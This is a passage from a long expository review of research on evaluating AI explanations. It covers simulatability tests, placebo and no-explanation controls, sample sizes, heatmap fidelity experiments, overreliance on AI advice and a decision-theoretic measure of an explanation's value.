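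With equal weighting, if 97% of explanations reveal the answer, the other 3% determine half of the score, so a few unusual items can change it a lot. The observer in these experiments was also a language model, T5, not a person. To check it, three of the researchers took the observer's role for 600 items, giving 1,800 responses in total. The correlation between their item-by-item scores and T5's was 0.29, where 1 would be perfect agreement. More recently, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reported that language models in this role can bypass the explanations.

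Experimenters with human participants can often prevent explanations from giving away the answer by explaining some inputs and testing people on others. Counterfactual tests do this automatically, because they explain an output that the participant already knows and then ask about a changed version of the input.

### An early controlled test

Hase and Bansal used both kinds of simulation to compare five explanation methods. They tested 32 undergraduates in person, all of whom had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified the film reviews, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

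Two of the methods already existed. LIME listed the most important words or facts with their weights, and Anchor gave a short rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model would very probably give the same output. Hase and Bansal adapted two more from image recognition. Prototype showed the most similar case from a small stored set, and Decision Boundary changed the input step by step until the output flipped. The fifth, Composite, combined the other four.

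The forward test had four phases:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with the true labels and the model's outputs.
2. They predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

In the counterfactual test, participants saw up to 32 inputs with their true labels and the model's outputs, and predicted the output for a changed version of each. They then repeated the task with explanations of the original outputs. Across both tests, participants were right about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on income records before seeing any explanations. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, once they had explanations. The first two columns divide the results by type of data, and the last two divide the same results by type of test.

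| Method | Reviews | Income records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant: LIME's on income records and Prototype's in the counterfactual test. The margins of error were roughly 8 to 13 points either way, so most of the other changes could be anything from a moderate harm to a substantial benefit. Even the two positive results need some caution, because in 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about one would be significant by luck if none of the methods worked.

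Hase and Bansal attributed any improvement between the two rounds to the explanations. But participants also saw the same material twice, and no group took the second round without explanations. In the counterfactual test, accuracy rose with all five methods, which could mean that they all helped a little or that people did better on their second attempt. In the forward test, accuracy fell with three of the five methods, so practice alone can't have helped much there.

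Individual test items suggest why some explanations didn't help. The model rated the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The changed version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the model rated it negative. Anchor's explanation was that the word "bittersweet" made a positive output very likely, but participants couldn't infer from this what the model would do without the word. LIME gave small weights to all three replaced words, so its users had no reason to expect the output to flip. Only 7 of 13 participants predicted this item correctly after seeing some kind of explanation.

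Hase and Bansal's test was small, and its models are simple by current standards. It was still better than earlier work because participants could not succeed by reading off the answer or knowing the subject. Under those conditions, popular explanation methods that had seemed obviously helpful produced few clear improvements.

### Controls that make a result interpretable

A separate group that saw no explanations would have shown whether practice accounted for Hase and Bansal's counterfactual results. Both groups would get the same examples, questions and number of attempts, so practice would affect them equally. Random assignment would make it unlikely that one group started out much better than the other.

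Even then, the group given explanations might do better for reasons unrelated to their content. A colourful heatmap could make people slow down or take the task more seriously. Placebo explanations control for this. For the loan model, a placebo could be a table in the same layout with random contributions, or a sentence that is true of every decision, such as "The model considered all the information in the application". If people do better with real explanations than with placebos, the content probably made the difference.

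A placebo explanation, such as a table of random contributions, may give people false beliefs about the model. People could then do better with a real explanation than with the placebo, even if the real explanation is no better than none. In the chess experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, people did clearly better with informative explanations than with placebos, but not clearly better than with no explanation. With only one comparison group, the conclusion would have depended on which one the researchers chose. Including both a placebo group and a no-explanation group costs more, but it lets researchers distinguish an explanation that helps from one that only does less harm than the placebo.

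Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, sample size and planned analysis before collecting data. It matters in simulation experiments because their results can be divided in many ways. Researchers who compare two kinds of data, two kinds of test and five methods will probably find something statistically significant, and readers need to know whether they were looking for it from the start. Baer and colleagues preregistered their experiment, including how many people they would recruit.

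The number of participants determines how small a gain an experiment can detect. One person's improvement from 12 to 15 correct answers out of 20 is weak evidence, because someone who can predict 60% of the outputs will get 15 or more right about one time in eight. Averaging over a group reduces the effect of luck, but people also differ in ability. If individual scores typically vary by about 15 percentage points around the average, then with 10 people in each group, the margin of error on the gain would be about 13 points either way, and a gain of 15 points would barely exceed it. With 50 in each group, the margin would be about 6 points.

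*Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) examined 206 peer-reviewed papers with user studies and found that 170 gave no reason for their sample size. Only 63 restricted their conclusions to the people they studied, for instance by writing that "participants preferred" a kind of explanation rather than that "people prefer" it.

Participants should also resemble the people who will use the explanations. Hase and Bansal required participants to have taken a course in computer science or statistics because the explanations relied on ideas such as conditional probability. Their results may apply to a bank's analysts, but loan applicants could find the same explanations much harder to use.

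Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, checked 607 explainability papers with user studies for these controls. They reported that most of the studies lacked reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a comparison with a baseline or placebo explanations. Most also did little to reflect real users and applications. The 607 papers are nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found, so tests with people are less rare than their search suggested, but many of these tests can't show whether the explanations made any difference.

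### When predicting the model is the wrong test

A well-controlled simulation test can still be a poor guide to how an explanation will work in practice, because few people use an AI system in order to predict its output. A loan officer, for example, wants to make good decisions about loans. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether researchers would reach the same conclusions when people predict an AI's output as when they make decisions with its help.

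In one experiment, researchers showed online workers 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which made errors on a quarter of the meals, gave two kinds of explanation. One showed four other meals that the AI considered similar, and the other listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. Each participant who got explanations saw one kind for half of the meals and the other kind for the rest.

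In the first experiment, 183 people did a proxy task, in which they saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 different people judged the fat content themselves. Eighteen had no help, 19 got the AI's recommendation alone, and 65 got recommendations with explanations.

| Measure | Similar meals | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct answers | 64% | 64% |
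| Predicting the AI: share who preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| Judging fat content: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judging fat content: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Judging fat content: share who preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |

People who predicted the AI's decisions preferred explanations that showed similar meals, while people who made their own decisions preferred explanations that listed ingredients. A team that had run only the proxy task of predicting the AI would have picked the explanation that decision-makers liked less. It would also have concluded that the two kinds worked equally well, although people were much better at catching the AI's mistakes when they saw similar meals.

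Decision-makers' preferences were also a poor guide to their performance. They trusted the ingredient lists more and found them more helpful, but accepted more wrong advice when shown the lists. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with nearly the same set-up and got the same main results.

The researchers suggest that people can't do the proxy task without studying the explanations. Someone judging a meal can ignore the explanation and follow the recommendation, and many people will if the explanation takes effort. Participants in the proxy task did find the ingredient lists more demanding. In a third study, 11 people judged the meals while saying their thoughts aloud, which probably made them pay more attention. Eight preferred the similar meals, as people in the proxy task had. This fits the researchers' theory, but the group was very small and mostly graduate students, so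 it could have differed from the online workers in other ways.

The proxy task also had two weaknesses that a better simulation test would avoid. Participants knew the true fat content, and the AI was right about three-quarters of the time, so anyone who always gave the true answer would have scored about 75%, well above the average of 64%. A test in which the AI was right and wrong equally often might have revealed a difference between the two kinds of explanation. The study also had no group without explanations, so we can't tell from the 64% whether either kind helped people predict the AI.

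The results are still a good reason not to substitute simulation tests for tests of decisions. A simulation test measures what people can work out about a model when they have to pay attention to it. That may be close to an auditor's task, but it is much further from the work of a loan officer, who may never read the explanation.

### What rating scales capture

Many researchers use an easier measure and ask people how well they think they understand the model. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies and separated such subjective measures from objective ones like forward simulation. Explanations generally made people feel they understood the model better, but had mixed effects on how well they did when tested. A study that relies on people's own ratings is therefore more likely to report that explanations help.

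The Explanation Satisfaction Scale, an established questionnaire, asks people how far they agree that an explanation is, for example, satisfying, complete and detailed enough. Rong and colleagues classify it as a measure of usability rather than understanding. That seems right, because an explanation can feel complete to someone who doesn't know what it left out.

Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate each explanation from 1 to 7 according to whether it showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME and Composite got the highest ratings, but Composite produced no clear improvement in prediction. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in prediction accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The range for income records was almost the same. Ratings and accuracy may be weakly related, but the ratings could not be used to tell which explanations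 had helped.

People may even give higher ratings to explanations that leak the answer. Hase and colleagues collected 902 ratings of written explanations from online workers, on a scale from 1 to 5. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone gave away the answer. For the sentence pairs, explanations that did averaged 3.21, and the rest averaged 3.02. The difference is small, but the leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) score predicted the ratings poorly.

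These questions may have failed because they were about the quality of the explanation, not the person's ability to predict the model. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a scale for rating predictability directly. People rate their agreement with six statements, including "I can tell which responses the system will likely give" and "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior". Each rating has seven levels, and the score is the average of the six ratings.

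Schuff and colleagues developed the scale much more carefully than researchers develop the one-off questions common in this field. They interviewed 40 people about what understanding and predicting an AI system meant to them, and wrote 60 candidate statements. Six experts removed those that were irrelevant or unclear. Another 25 people put the remaining statements into their own words, which exposed further ambiguities and helped reduce the list to 12. Then 200 people rated the 12 statements after watching one of five invented systems that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. The researchers kept the six statements that worked best.

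Answers to the six statements were highly consistent, with a reliability of 0.96 out of 1. This means that the statements measure the same thing, but not necessarily what they were meant to measure. Better evidence of that is that ratings varied with how predictable the invented systems were. Some systems came with few examples, and some gave inconsistent answers for the same shape. Differences between the five systems accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings.

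In a second study, Schuff and colleagues compared the scale with people's actual predictions. Another 200 people saw 20 short restaurant reviews and a simple program's verdict on each, then predicted its verdicts on new reviews. The program added up a positive or negative score for every word, so the researchers could show exactly how much each word contributed to the verdict. Some participants saw these contributions as a heatmap, some saw them as a bar chart, and some saw no explanation. For two further groups without explanations, the researchers added random noise to the word scores.

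People who saw heatmaps felt better able to predict the program than those who saw bar charts of the same numbers, but their predictions were no better. Neither display noticeably improved predictions compared with no explanation. One likely reason is that both showed only how important a word was, not whether it counted for or against the restaurant. The noise made people's predictions clearly worse, but they felt just as able to predict the program as before.

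Across all participants, the correlation between the scale and correct predictions was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Schuff and colleagues found a moderate positive relationship in a statistical model that also accounted for trust, another questionnaire on understanding, and several other factors. This is weaker evidence than a plain correlation, because the scale overlaps heavily with the other questionnaire and the result may depend on which factors the model includes. In the same analysis, people who trusted the program more made worse predictions.

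The scale may still be useful, because how predictable a system feels could affect whether people are willing to use it. A designer also needs both measures to find out that users feel sure but predict badly. People noticed when a system was hard to predict with the coloured shapes, but not with the restaurant reviews. Schuff and colleagues suspect this was because people already had their own opinion of each review and mistook it for knowledge of the program.

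## Do more faithful explanations give people a better understanding?

Most work on fidelity assumes that more accurate explanations help people understand a model better. Some studies have tested this by scoring several attribution methods for fidelity, running a simulation test with each, and checking whether the methods with higher scores helped people predict the model better. They mostly found no clear link, but the methods they compared differed in many ways besides accuracy. A 2026 experiment that changed only the accuracy of the explanations found that large errors do make a model harder to predict.

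### Six kinds of heatmap on three tasks

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 online workers to learn how an image classifier behaves. After screening, they kept about 240 people for each of three tasks:

- Huskies and wolves, with a classifier that went by the background (snow or grass) instead of the animal.
- Leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape.
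- Kit foxes and red foxes, which a standard ImageNet classifier often confused.

Participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones, and did this three times. While studying, most groups also saw heatmaps from one of six attribution methods. One group saw none, and another saw a placebo heatmap that marked eye-catching parts of the photograph without using the classifier. Nobody saw heatmaps during the tests, so the heatmaps could not reveal the answers. For the huskies and the foxes, the classifier was wrong on half of the photographs, so recognising the animals didn't help participants predict its answers.

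The measure of usefulness was a ratio:

utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

In the third husky test, people who had trained with Grad-CAM predicted 84.1% of the answers, compared with 62.9% for people who had trained without heatmaps, a ratio of 1.34. The table combines all three tests, and an asterisk marks methods that were significantly better than no heatmap.

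| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The ratios are hard to compare between tasks. People without heatmaps already predicted about 75% of the answers for leaves correctly, so even perfect predictions would have given a ratio of only 1.33. But the results within each task are clear enough. Several methods helped people notice the classifier was using the background, some helped with the leaves, and none helped with the foxes.

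Colin and colleagues then compared each method's usefulness with its deletion score. The link was weak and, if anything, negative. On the two tasks where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. The scores also didn't explain why every method failed on the fox task. Each task gives only six points to compare, one per method, so the evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests. It also relies on the deletion score, which ranks methods differently depending on what replaces the removed pixels. The score could therefore be a poor measure of faithfulness, and more faithful explanations might still help.

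The researchers looked for other reasons why heatmaps fail. They used the size of each heatmap as a compressed image file to estimate its complexity. Simpler heatmaps were more useful on the husky task, but the results for leaves were inconclusive. The similarity of the highlighted regions in the two classes was a better predictor. Across all methods and tasks, the more alike these regions looked, the less useful the heatmaps were. A heatmap can show that the classifier used a fox's ears, but not whether it responded to their width or shape, so it isn't much help if the two species have similar ears. With only three tasks, however, some other peculiarity of the fox photographs could have produced the same pattern.

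*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies of heatmaps, also found that how much heatmaps help depends on the task. They helped most consistently when people had to detect a bias in a model. They consistently failed to help people understand why a model confused similar classes, though only three publications support this, including the paper by Colin and colleagues. Only 14 of the 68 studies compared people's performance with automatic scores.

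### What else differs between methods

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation with 166 people who had degrees in information or communication technology. For each of 12 image classes, participants saw three photographs with heatmaps and estimated how often the classifier got that class right. They then predicted which of six more photographs it would classify correctly.

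Estimates were off by about 18 percentage points on average with Grad-CAM, 20 with guided backpropagation and 21 with LIME. Grad-CAM's advantage was small but statistically significant. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. Yet guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven automatic metrics, including deletion. Its heatmaps had hardly changed in the original randomisation test, so these scores are not strong evidence that it reflects what a network has learned.

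Kares and colleagues also checked whether, within each method, heatmaps with better scores led to better estimates. Better deletion scores went with better estimates for LIME and guided backpropagation, but better insertion scores went with worse estimates for LIME. Individual results like these deserve little weight because the team ran 21 such comparisons on only 12 classes, and their statistical model allowed for differences between people but not between classes.

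The heatmaps also looked different. Grad-CAM's colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, LIME's photograph was faint, and guided backpropagation had no photograph behind it. Every group could see the original photograph just above the heatmap, but Grad-CAM's users may have found it easier to tell which parts of the photograph the colours marked. Their better estimates may therefore be partly due to how the heatmaps were displayed.

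Baer and colleagues argue that comparisons between methods can't isolate the effect of accuracy, because methods also differ in complexity and appearance. For example, sharply focused heatmaps tend to get better deletion scores, but people may struggle to read them if they consist of scattered dots. Methods with good deletion scores would then seem less useful, even if accuracy itself helped. Baer and colleagues add that the methods in these studies often had similar fidelity scores, so any effect on people might have been too small to detect.

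The choice of task can hide an effect too. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 laypeople and 11 experts whether a classifier's labels for photographs were correct. For two attribution methods, they correlated laypeople's accuracy with how well each heatmap matched a box someone had drawn around the object. The highest correlation was 0.22, and most were close to zero. But people could often judge the label from the photograph alone, even when the heatmap fitted the object badly. Overlap with a hand-drawn box is also closer to a measure of plausibility than of fidelity, so the result is weak evidence about whether faithful explanations help.

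### An experiment that changed only the accuracy

Baer and colleagues avoided these problems by inventing both the AI and its explanations. Each chart was a line of 200 points that rose and fell at random. They added a peak to the charts in Class A and a valley to those in Class B, always 30 points wide but in a random position. The line's random peaks and valleys were of similar size, so the added one was hard to spot by eye, but a heatmap highlighted it.

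The highlighting looked the same for a peak as for a valley, so people couldn't tell the class from the heatmap alone. They had to look at the line underneath and learn which shape went with which class. To make the explanations less accurate, the researchers moved the highlighting left or right until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the added shape, keeping the colours, smoothness and general appearance the same. Each of the 200 participants saw explanations at only one level of accuracy. In the test phase, guessing would have given 50% correct answers.

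| Correctness of explanations | People | Average accuracy of predictions | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points |

The averages fall at every step, but some of the differences could be due to chance. A conventional significance test checks whether accuracy is lower in one group than in another. If the result isn't significant, there may be no difference, or the experiment may have been too small to detect one. Baer and colleagues therefore added a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data can rule out a loss of 10 percentage points or more. They chose 10 points because it means two extra mistakes in 20 predictions.

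| Comparison | Change in points | 95% confidence interval | Significantly lower? | Loss of 10 points or more ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% against 100% | −6.6 | −14.8 to +1.7 | No | No |
| 70% against 100% | −14.6 | −22.2 to −7.0 | Yes | No |
| 55% against 100% | −16.5 | −24.0 to −9.0 | Yes | No |
| 70% against 85% | −8.1 | −14.2 to −1.9 | Yes | No |
| 55% against 70% | −1.9 | −7.0 to +3.2 | No | Yes |

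For 85% against 100%, neither test gave a positive result. The best estimate is a loss of 6.6 points, but the data are compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of almost 15 points. The first test narrowly missed significance, with a p-value of 0.059 against the usual limit of 0.05. These results don't show that people can tolerate explanations that are 15% off.

The result was inconclusive largely because people with fully correct explanations differed so much from each other. The researchers had planned for a standard deviation of 17.3 points, but in that group it was 23.7. With this much variation, an experiment would need about 125 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 6.6 points.

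Baer and colleagues suggest that there is a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make no difference. But the last step could also be flat simply because accuracy had little room left to fall. Average accuracy had already dropped by 6.6 points, then by 8.1, to 54.4%, only a little better than guessing.

### Who learned to predict the AI

The average of 69% for fully correct explanations is misleading because the scores fell into two clusters. Of the 51 people in that group, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, while many of the others scored close to chance. Nobody got more than 15 right with explanations that were 70% or 55% correct. Inaccurate explanations reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, almost to zero in these two groups, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

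In this task, people needed fairly accurate explanations to do well, but more than half of those with perfect ones still fell short of 16. The experiment doesn't show why. When asked what pattern the AI used, six people in that group described only the highlighting and not the line beneath it. They may not have realised that the heatmap was meant to show them where to look, a problem that more faithful explanations wouldn't solve.

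Answers to the same question showed that some people could predict the AI without correctly describing its rule. Two researchers independently judged whether each answer mentioned local peaks or valleys. They agreed on 86.5% of the answers and settled the rest by discussion. Of the 51 people given fully correct explanations, 14 named the right pattern, and 12 of those 14 had predicted at least 16 of the AI's answers correctly. Another 11 people in that group also predicted at least 16 correctly, but nine of them described a different pattern, such as the overall trend, and two reported none.

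Some of the 11 may have known more than they could put into words, since the shapes were abstract and the answers short. Others may have learned a habit that worked, such as matching the highlighted shape to a class, without realising that this was the AI's rule. Someone who depends on the highlighting in this way might struggle without it, but the experiment didn't test people without heatmaps. Conversely, with explanations that were 85% correct, 17 people named the right pattern but only 8 of them predicted at least 16 answers correctly.

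### Ratings and the scores for contrasting cases

People's own ratings were a poor guide to how well they could predict the AI. When the explanations were fully correct, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55% correctness, 37% still agreed, although nobody in that group had predicted more than 15 of the 20 answers. Baer and colleagues had asked participants how much they agreed with five statements about the explanations. In the group with fully correct explanations, the correlations between these ratings and prediction accuracy ranged from 0.28 to 0.43. In the other groups, most were close to zero. Ratings would therefore be least reliable when the explanations were inaccurate, which is when a developer would most need a warning.

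When researchers test contrasting cases, which they call counterfactual explanations, with people, they still usually ask for ratings. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) showed each of 167 online participants 12 explanations from a set of 85. The explanations came from models that classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, estimated obesity levels, or predicted heart disease. Each explanation was a table showing the original case beside the contrasting one. Participants judged whether the prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying.

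The researchers averaged the five ratings and compared them with seven automatic metrics, such as the number of changed features and the size of the changes. Across all 85 explanations, only one metric correlated significantly with the ratings, at 0.31. It measures how much closer the changed case is to known examples of its new class than to those of any other class. The other six correlations were all weaker than 0.1. Another metric, which measures how unrelated the changed features are to each other, correlated with the ratings in opposite directions on the mushroom and obesity data.

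Combining metrics didn't help much either. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations with several kinds of statistical model. On average, the models predicted ratings less accurately than always guessing the mean would have. But each data set had only 25 to 30 explanations, enough to reliably detect strong correlations (0.5 or more) but not moderate ones. The study makes it unlikely that any of these metrics could replace people's ratings, but some may still be moderately correlated with them.

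The study doesn't establish whether the metrics track understanding, because nobody had to predict what a model would do. It also doesn't test fidelity in the most basic sense. Every contrasting case did change the model's output and so was true of the model, and the metrics mostly measured other qualities.

Two other papers report similar mismatches. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) examined Shapley explanations with analysts and found that none of the standard criteria was associated with higher ratings for clarity or confidence. Analysts were less confident when explanations involved fewer factors, although designers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to understand. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) also found that common metrics disagreed with users' preferences, but its own model of how users choose predicted the preferred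 explanation about 84% of the time. A metric designed around users' preferences can therefore match them much better than the usual metrics do, but the explanations people prefer may not be the ones that help them predict the model.

### What a better fidelity score is worth to a user

The experiment by Baer and colleagues is the best evidence that accuracy itself affects understanding. But correctness in this experiment is the share of the highlighting that is in the right place, and the scores that researchers publish, such as deletion scores, can't be converted into that share. Two published methods with different deletion scores could differ in correctness as much as the 100% and 70% groups, or so little that no user would notice. A developer who wants to claim that a small improvement in a score helps people has to test that improvement on people.

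The synthetic task also differs from real ones in ways that could make accuracy matter more or less. The AI's rule involved a single shape in one place. Most real models are more complicated, so fewer people might learn to predict them, even with perfect explanations. The errors in the explanations were also simple, because the highlighting was always in one piece and only its position was wrong. Real attributions may scatter their errors across the input or repeatedly highlight the wrong kind of feature. People might learn to ignore scattered errors but learn a false rule from consistent ones.

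An explanation's accuracy may matter less when the material is familiar, because people can rely on what they already know. The review of 68 studies found that changing the quality of heatmaps usually had little effect on performance. In one study, for example, people estimated ages from photographs of faces about equally well with normal and distorted heatmaps. But they were judging the faces, not predicting a model's output, so they could ignore the heatmap.

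The experiment had no group without explanations, so we cannot tell whether the 70% and 55% explanations drew people away from a pattern they might have found alone or gave them too little help. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to show users a mediocre explanation or none.

The invented AI was also never wrong, so an explanation that showed its rule correctly also showed the right way to classify the charts. With the husky classifier, an accurate explanation points to the snow, and a user has to accept that the model is using something irrelevant to the animal. Baer and colleagues propose varying the accuracy of the AI and of its explanations separately, to find out whether people notice a flawed rule when an explanation shows it correctly.

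## Do explanations improve the decisions people make with AI?

A person can know exactly how a model works and still miss the case where it goes wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found this in experiments with 3,800 online workers, who estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with a model's help. Everyone who had the model saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the model's formula. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment.

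The shorter formula used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. People who saw it were the best at predicting the model's output. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who used the eight-fact model without seeing its formula. That was a missed opportunity, because the model's predictions were more accurate on average than the estimates people made after seeing them.

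The last apartments in the test were unusual. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

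Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd layout. People who understood the formula had also just predicted the model's high price, so they may have had that figure in mind when they made their own estimate. In a third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer did any harm.

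The fourth experiment didn't ask participants to predict the model's output. Showing the formula still did harm, so having a predicted figure in mind can't have been the whole cause. Half of the participants also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model's price more, and among them the formula no longer made a significant difference. People predict the model's output by attending to the formula, but they have to attend to the apartment to catch its mistake.

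### Overreliance and teams that beat both members

Overreliance means accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance avoids both, but people can't manage this perfectly because they don't know in advance which advice is wrong. They can realistically aim to follow the AI where it is more likely to be right than they are, and to overrule it elsewhere.

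An explanation that makes advice more convincing can reduce underreliance and increase overreliance by the same amount. Suppose a person makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right in 80 of them, so that rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer:

| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 74 | 12 | 74 + 8 = 82 |
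| With explanations | 78 | 16 | 78 + 4 = 82 |

The person now accepts the advice 94 times instead of 86, but makes just as many mistakes.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found a more basic problem with earlier studies. Many had reported that explanations helped because people with an explained AI did better than people alone. But in every study the researchers listed, the AI would have done better still without the person. With fake hotel reviews, for instance, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI 75%, and the AI alone 87%. In the experiment on the fat content of meals, the figures were 46%, 74% and 75%. Bansal and colleagues therefore set a higher standard, which they call complementary performance:

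accuracy of the team > accuracy of the person alone, and > accuracy of the AI alone

The study tested this on three tasks where people and the AI were about equally good. Participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions. Some people worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. Each group had about 100 people. A bonus for high accuracy gave them a reason not to copy the AI.

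On beer reviews, people working alone averaged 82% accuracy. Seeing the AI's answer and confidence raised this to 89%, higher than either people or the AI achieved alone. When the words supporting the AI's answer were also highlighted, accuracy was 88%. People working with the AI also outperformed both on the other two tasks, but no kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing the AI's answer and confidence. This was true even of explanations that one of the researchers wrote by hand, so a poor attribution method was not the only reason explanations failed to help.

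Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, much as in the invented table. People who saw reasons for the AI's answer caught fewer of its mistakes on beer reviews and law questions, but more on book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy to spot, and that people who spotted them became more wary. Participants learned the right answer after each item, which would have made it easier to notice mistakes and become wary.

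The team also tried explanations that gave reasons for both answers when the AI's confidence was low, and only for the AI's answer otherwise. People agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low. But doubting the AI helped only when they found the right answer themselves, and overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

### What an explanation could add

An explanation may fail to improve decisions because people used it badly or because it contained nothing useful to them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes a way to tell which. It treats an explanation as a signal, like a weather forecast, and values it by how much better a person can do on a particular decision after receiving it.

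The analysis starts with a list of possible actions, a list of possible true states, and a payoff for each combination. For example, a loan officer can approve or refuse a loan, and the applicant will or won't repay. The payoff could be 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a mistake, or the bank's profit or loss. The researchers also need data on how often each state occurs with each piece of information.

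They then imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows all these frequencies and always chooses the best action. If this person receives information V, the average payoff is

R(V) = average over the values v of V of [highest expected payoff of any action, given v]

R(none) is the payoff from always taking the single best action, without knowing anything about the individual case. B is the average payoff that real people achieve. The framework's three quantities are:

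best attainable value = R(case) − R(none)

value beyond what people already use = R(case) − R(people's decisions)

effect on people = B(with explanation) − B(without explanation)

The best attainable value is the most anyone could gain from the information in the case. If it is small, no explanation can help much. The value beyond what people already use accounts for what they can do without the explanation. R(people's decisions) is what the ideal decision-maker would earn from seeing only those decisions. A randomised experiment measures the effect on people, which can be negative.

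The formula for the best attainable value doesn't mention the explanation at all. This is because Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation calculated from the case and the model's output is worth nothing to an ideal decision-maker who already has both:

R(case, output, explanation) = R(case, output)

The ideal decision-maker already knows everything the explanation could reveal about the true state. Real people miss some of the information in a case, so an explanation can improve their decisions, but only up to the ceiling of R(case). People may also know something that isn't in the AI's data, for example because a loan officer has met the applicant. The researchers then add people's own decisions to the case information when they estimate the ceiling.

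The choice of payoff matters because some mistakes do more harm than others. In a medical example by Guo and colleagues, the payoff for a biopsy is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while the payoff for no biopsy is always 0.5. Using the scans and records perfectly would add about 0.12 to the average payoff. Four kinds of explanation, including LIME and SHAP, carried much less information about the disease on their own than the scans and records did.

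### A worked example

Suppose a loan officer has to judge whether applicants will repay, and half of them will. A correct judgement earns 1 and a mistake earns 0, so the average payoff is the same as accuracy. An AI is right in 80% of cases, and the officer always follows it. The bank then adds a signal that marks each piece of advice as strong or weak. The AI is right in 95% of the 70% of cases marked strong, and in 45% of the 30% marked weak. Its overall accuracy has not changed:

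0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.665 + 0.135 = 80%

In the weak cases, the officer would be right 70% of the time without the AI. Following the AI in the strong cases and deciding alone in the weak ones gives

0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.665 + 0.21 = 87.5%

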